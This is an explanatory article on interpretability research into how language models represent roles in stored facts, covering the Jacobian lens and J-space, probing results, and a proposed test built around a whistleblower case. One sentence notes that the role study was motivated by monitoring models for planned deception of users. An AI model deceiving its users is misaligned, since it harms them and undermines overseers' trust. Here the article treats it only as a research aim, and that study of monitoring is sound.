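The division into two kinds measures how much an answer relies on the person's name, not co-occurrence. Cheang and colleagues attribute associated hallucinations to statistical associations, such as the one between Obama and Chicago, but they never counted names in the training text. An answer could also depend on the name because the model has merged two people or stored a relation backwards, giving a man's son as his father. Or the model might guess from the spelling. Someone called Hask probably has a father called Hask, and blocking the name would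 remove this clue even if the model had never heard of the family. But such guesses should be at least as common for obscure people, who produced hardly any associated hallucinations, so spelling probably explains few of these errors.

The boundary is also somewhat arbitrary. It is an average, so some right answers fall below it too, and an error just below it may still depend a good deal on the person. The labels are also based on attention to the name, which makes it less surprising that the two kinds look so different to a detector based on that same attention. The other detectors don't have this problem to the same degree.

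### Words a model is ready to say

Another approach is to translate activations into words. If the translation produced "whistleblower" at Quill's name and "defendant" at Hask's, that would at least be a clue to what the model represents. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced one such tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

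For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation affects the model's final activations at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into vocabulary scores in the usual way gives a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, across many contexts. For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the list just before the model answered. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

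The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but it has a large influence on what the model reports. The researchers split the model's representations of concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space, and repeated the swap with each part. Swapping the part inside put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside.

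However, the readout is a list of words without grammar, and the researchers acknowledge that "spider", "legs" and "eight" appearing together doesn't show how these concepts fit together. It is also unclear how much the J-space can reveal about stored facts, because Anthropic's summary of the research says it isn't involved in recalling simple ones. The word "whistleblower" could therefore be missing from the list even if the model had stored Quill's role and could recall it.

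### Looking for roles in the J-space

The Anthropic researchers suggested that the J-space might have more structure than a list of words reveals. In *A Bag of Concepts?* (November 2026), Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues tested whether it encodes roles. They were interested in monitoring models for signs of deception. A monitor that detects only the concepts "model", "user" and "deceive" wouldn't show whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to deceive the model.

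The experiment used 2,400 sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. Each person appeared in both roles, in both positions and in four kinds of construction. The experiment tested whether a linear probe could read the roles from the activation at the end of each sentence. The probe received either the whole residual stream, the J-space part (made from 16 J-lens directions), everything except that part, or a random subspace of the same size.

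| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Everything except the J-space part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Probes, for which chance is 0.5, can read the roles almost perfectly from the residual stream, but they do worse on the J-space part than on a random subspace. More flexible probes didn't change this.

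The high scores come from probes trained and tested on the same pairs of people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs and tested on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.28 for the whole residual stream, well below chance. Every part of the activation gave a similar result, so they attribute the drop to the test setup. At the person's own token, the whole residual stream scored between 0.59 and 0.64 on new pairs, and the J-space part scored between 0.51 and 0.52. A random subspace scored between 0.58 and 0.71, so the evidence for a general "agent" signal is weak even there.

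The near-perfect scores are therefore mostly evidence that the models encode whether the doctor or the nurse is the agent, and much weaker evidence that they encode agents in general. That would help explain why Denning and colleagues' classifiers, which had to work on new constructions, mostly stayed below 60%. Two pairs of people are also very few to learn a general rule from.

Dawlah and colleagues then tried to change the roles. For each person, they fitted a direction meant to make the model treat that person more as the agent, and pushed the activations along it. In Gemma 3 12B, this made the model more likely to name the person as the agent, and pushing the other way made it less likely. Changing the role itself should also have narrowed the gap between the model's answers for sentences where the person was the agent and those where they were the patient. But the push changed that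 gap no more than a push along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence.

This negative result is hard to interpret because a check on the editing method failed. Using the J-lens to swap one person for another, such as the doctor for the nurse, should have changed the other person's probability by at least 0.05, but the largest change in any model was 0.0048. Editing the J-space may therefore have failed to change a person's role only because the edits were too weak.

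In a final experiment, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions and compared the damage on questions about roles with the damage on questions about which person fits a description:

role-specific damage = share of role margin lost − share of description margin lost

In Gemma 3 27B, removing the tested subspace at the person's token caused role-specific damage of 0.275 to the margin, which measures how strongly the model favors the right answer. Removing a random subspace caused damage of 0.006. Accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on descriptions stayed at 92%. Qwen showed no such damage. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on roles fell from 88% to 74%, but accuracy on descriptions also fell, so the loss may not be specific to roles.

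In at least one model, Gemma 3 27B, the J-space contributes to answers about roles, even though a probe can hardly read roles from it. This was the largest of the Gemma models tested and the only model trained to follow instructions, and we can't tell from the study whether its size or its instruction training matters. Dawlah and colleagues infer that the J-space doesn't contribute to these answers in the other two models, because the method did detect an effect in Gemma 3 27B. That goes a little too far, since a method that works on one model may miss the same effect in another.

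### A test for one stored fact

All of the role tests used sentences in the prompt, but their design can be adapted to a fact in the weights, such as (Quill, reported, Hask), as one of Dawlah and colleagues' examples shows. They asked a model "Who treated someone?" after each sentence below and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

| Sentence | log [P(doctor) / P(lawyer)] |
|---|---|
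| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

Averaging different pairs of rows separates the effects of role and word order. Making the doctor the agent adds about 10.3 to the score, and mentioning the doctor first adds only 0.9. The average of all four scores is 3.4 in the doctor's favor, presumably because doctors treat people more often than lawyers do.

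With a stored fact, there is no sentence to vary, so researchers have to vary the question. Let s(Hask | prompt) be the log of the probability of "Hask" divided by the probability of another name from the case, such as the prosecutor's. Two contrasts then measure whether the model distinguishes the roles:

Quill contrast = s(Hask | "Quill reported") − s(Hask | "Quill was reported by")

Hask contrast = s(Quill | "Hask was reported by") − s(Quill | "Hask reported")

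The second contrast includes the reverse question and corrects a bias in the first. Prosecutors are more likely to report people than to be reported, so the prosecutor's name fits better after "reported by" and worse after "reported". This raises the Quill contrast and lowers the Hask contrast by about the same amount. The table shows invented results with a bias of 1 and, where the model represents the roles, a role effect of 3.

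| What the model has stored | Quill contrast | Hask contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link between the names, without roles | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The roles, but reachable only from Quill's name | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| The roles, reachable from both names | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| The roles backwards | −2 | −4 | −3 |

Someone who measured only the Quill contrast might think that the model in the first row had learned a little about roles. The real bias would be unknown, so researchers should estimate it with people the model has never encountered from the same professions. As with simpler tests of roles, they should also use many wordings, such as "The person Quill turned in was", and repeat each test with an accurate article in the prompt.

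A namesake provides another control. If there is also a swimmer called Mara Quill, researchers can ask the same questions about "Mara Quill, the swimmer". Hask should no longer be a likely answer. If the contrasts stay the same, the model has attached the fact to the name rather than to the engineer.

The intervention requires activations, so outsiders can carry it out only on models with open weights. It also requires several dozen other cases that the model knows about:

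1. Train a linear probe on activations at the names of people in those cases, to distinguish those who reported someone from those who were reported. Match the two groups by profession and fame.
2. Test the probe on people from cases that were not in its training data, and compare it with a probe trained on shuffled labels.
3. Reverse the activation at Quill's name along the probe's direction, and measure the Quill contrast again.
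4. Make edits of the same size along random directions, and check that the model's answers about Quill's employer and birthplace stay the same.
5. Check that editing at this point can change the answer at all, by replacing the whole activation at Quill's name with the one for Mara Lind, who reported Reyes. The model should now answer "Reyes" when asked whom Quill reported.

If the model has stored the relation and uses the signal the probe found, reversing the signal should make "Hask" less likely after "Quill reported" and more likely after "Quill was reported by". If the signal is only a label on Quill's name, reversing it might lead the model to call her guilty, but it shouldn't change which of the two prompts makes "Hask" more likely.

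| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Contrasts are large with the article and no larger than the bias without it | The weights lack the roles, or these questions don't retrieve them |
| Only the Quill contrast exceeds the bias | The model has the roles but can't reach them from Hask's name |
| Both contrasts exceed the bias | The model can reach the roles from either name |
| The swimmer gets the same results as the engineer | The model has attached the fact to a name shared by two people |
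| The edit reverses the Quill contrast and leaves other facts alone | The model uses a role signal that it also uses for other people |
| The edit changes who is guilty but not the contrast | The model has a label for Quill, not a relation between her and Hask |
| The edit changes nothing, but the replacement with Lind works | The probe's direction isn't what the model uses, though another one may be |
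| The replacement with Lind fails too | Nothing about the relation, since the edits don't reach the answer |

If both contrasts are large across many wordings, disappear for the swimmer and reverse after the edit, a name–topic association can't explain the results. A failed edit, on its own, would be weak evidence that the relation is missing. Dawlah and colleagues' probes barely carried over to new people, even in models that answer most questions about roles correctly. Stored roles might not carry over either, if the model encodes them separately for each person.

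A convincing case that the relation is missing would need a comparison with other people. Suppose the model passes the tests for thirty whistleblowers who have received about as much coverage as Quill. For her, it readily links both names to bribery, but the contrasts never exceed the bias, even when the model can reason in writing before it answers. The method, the wording or a general weakness with roles then can't easily explain the failure. The most likely explanation is that the model learned who was involved in the case but not who reported whom.
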